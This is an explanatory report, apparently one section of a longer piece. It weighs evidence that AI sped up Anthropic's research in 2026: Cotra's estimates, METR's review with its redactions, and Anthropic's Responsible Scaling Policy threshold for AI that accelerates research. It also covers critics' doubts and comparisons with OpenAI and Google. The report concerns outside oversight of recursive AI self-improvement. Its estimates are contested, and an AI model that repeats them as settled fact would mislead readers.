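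2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research effort rises with the square root of the work, so the work has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the help researchers need by now is tenfold.

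Her estimate is sensitive to the figure of two. Suppose that better methods and more computing power each accounted for half of progress before October 2025, that computing power keeps growing at the same rate, and that AI causes all of the speed-up. If overall progress is now *a* times as fast, methods have to improve 2*a* − 1 times as fast, and by step 2 the researchers have to work (2*a* − 1)² times as fast. The table applies these formulas to METR's range, without the correction in step 3.

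| Overall progress | Improvement in methods | Researchers' speed | Most of the old work that AI can have left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 39% |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 11% |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 4% |

The last column is one divided by the researchers' speed. If people now work nine times as fast, the tasks AI doesn't help with can have taken up at most a ninth of their time before. Coding and debugging might account for 60% of a researcher's time, but probably not the remaining 89%. So if the pace of progress has doubled and Cotra's assumptions hold, AI must be helping with more than writing code, perhaps including the choice of experiments. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI that only did routine engineering quickly would be enough to explain it.

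This is probably the most direct inference from the company's speed to the models' skill, but it relies on a simple formula. Researchers' work has to speed up less if AI helps Anthropic get more out of each chip, and more if extra thinking is a poor substitute for experiments.

Anthropic's staff report gains of this size. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, about double their estimate for the earlier Mythos 5. Cotra thinks this fits her tenfold estimate surprisingly well. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company equally. For example, an engineer who finishes her code quickly may still have to wait for chips.

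Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier Anthropic figure, shows how vague such claims can be. It asks whether Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if all its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Its author thought such a gain very unlikely. An engineer who honestly reports a fourfold gain could mean something much smaller, such as writing four times as much code. Anthropic has warned that the eightfold rise in code per engineer since its early years almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

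### Anthropic's threshold and its response

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. By Cotra's account, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. This may be right, but METR compared the current rate with a period that may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had a faster sustained period before AI contributed much, using it as the baseline would lower the ratio.

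In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests no longer showed further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up of more than two times plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In a second report in November, METR wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group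 says*).

Anthropic published its next estimates in system cards, the documents that companies release with new models. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, so Anthropic had still not found a sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models, which add a few data points at the end of the graph.

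Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, responded on the day METR published its review. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

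Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model, while the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

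At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he also announced that the next model's initial training would be delayed by at least six weeks, and that a new frontier model couldn't be used during its first 14 days for research that makes future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since the company is the only source for both the original and new dates.

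### Critics of the evidence

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of intelligence explosions who thinks METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is much more alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the unredacted report. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

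Some critics also doubt that METR can be an effective check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR doesn't take money from AI companies for its work, but Anthropic decides whether METR's staff can come back. This dependence evidently didn't stop METR from publishing conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including criticism of the public risk report. It could still affect which questions METR asks or how hard it pushes for more data.

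Anthropic's commercial incentives were mixed. It was about to go public, and investors might like a company whose research is speeding up, but they might also worry about regulation or an accident. These incentives are a good reason to want the evidence behind METR's estimate, but not a reason to reject it.

### Records from other companies and other measures

In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly close to complete by the end of that year. However, the share can't grow 26-fold again, and the work already handed over was presumably the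 easiest to hand over.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. In November, it reportedly rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, a model reached that level if it helped every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. If that definition still applies, the rating is about how much the model helps researchers, not whether it can do their research for them.

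Naam thinks AI shows much less ability on real work than on benchmarks. He calculates that AI at OpenAI completes real research tasks 80% of the time when they would take a person about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for vague or impossible tasks. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Extrapolating from the models' scores on the Epoch index gives about nine hours at OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours at Google, which is 41 times as long. By Naam's account, the OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts had predicted.

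Naam's data and METR's estimate can both be right. A researcher who hands off 30 tasks of 15 minutes each a day saves most of a working day, even if no single task is long or difficult. Requiring 80% success may also be too strict when it takes only a minute to notice that an agent has failed and restart it, because an agent that succeeds half the time is then still very useful. But somebody still has to know which 30 tasks will add up to a research project.

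METR's own tests of released models are also running into limits. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### From a faster company to a better designer

When a company's progress doubles, its people, models and computers are together producing improvements faster than before. If METR is right about the cause, this is strong evidence that AI can make a large contribution to AI research. The evidence is much broader than a faster kernel or a rewritten scaffold, because it concerns everything Anthropic does to improve its models. Walsh's observation that AI systems had contributed nothing to improving their own algorithms would then no longer be close to true.

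We don't learn whether people or AI did the designing. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A model could therefore greatly speed up the company's work while people choose the questions, interpret the results and decide which methods go into the next model. The agents in the shadow evaluations were good engineers but badly needed someone to tell them when they were on the wrong track, which suggests why this arrangement might work so well.

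Some evidence suggests that less of this guidance is needed than before. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement, Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Nobody has audited the figure, and a vague coding task is still much narrower than an open research question.

We also can't infer from the company's speed where the models' skill came from. Anthropic might have sped up because its models became more intelligent in general, as Good would expect, or because it trained them heavily on programming and machine learning. The graph would look the same in both cases, because AECI measures the models that the research produced, while Good's assumption is about the ability of the models used to do the research.

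For a more direct test, Anthropic could randomly assign teams its newest model or the previous one and compare their progress over several months. If a model that scores 10% higher on the index made its team only slightly faster, general capability would be adding little design skill. Amodei's 14-day rule creates a small version of this comparison, because capabilities researchers have to use the older model for two weeks. But at 29 points a year, Anthropic gains only about one point on AECI in that time, less than the gap between some versions of the same model.
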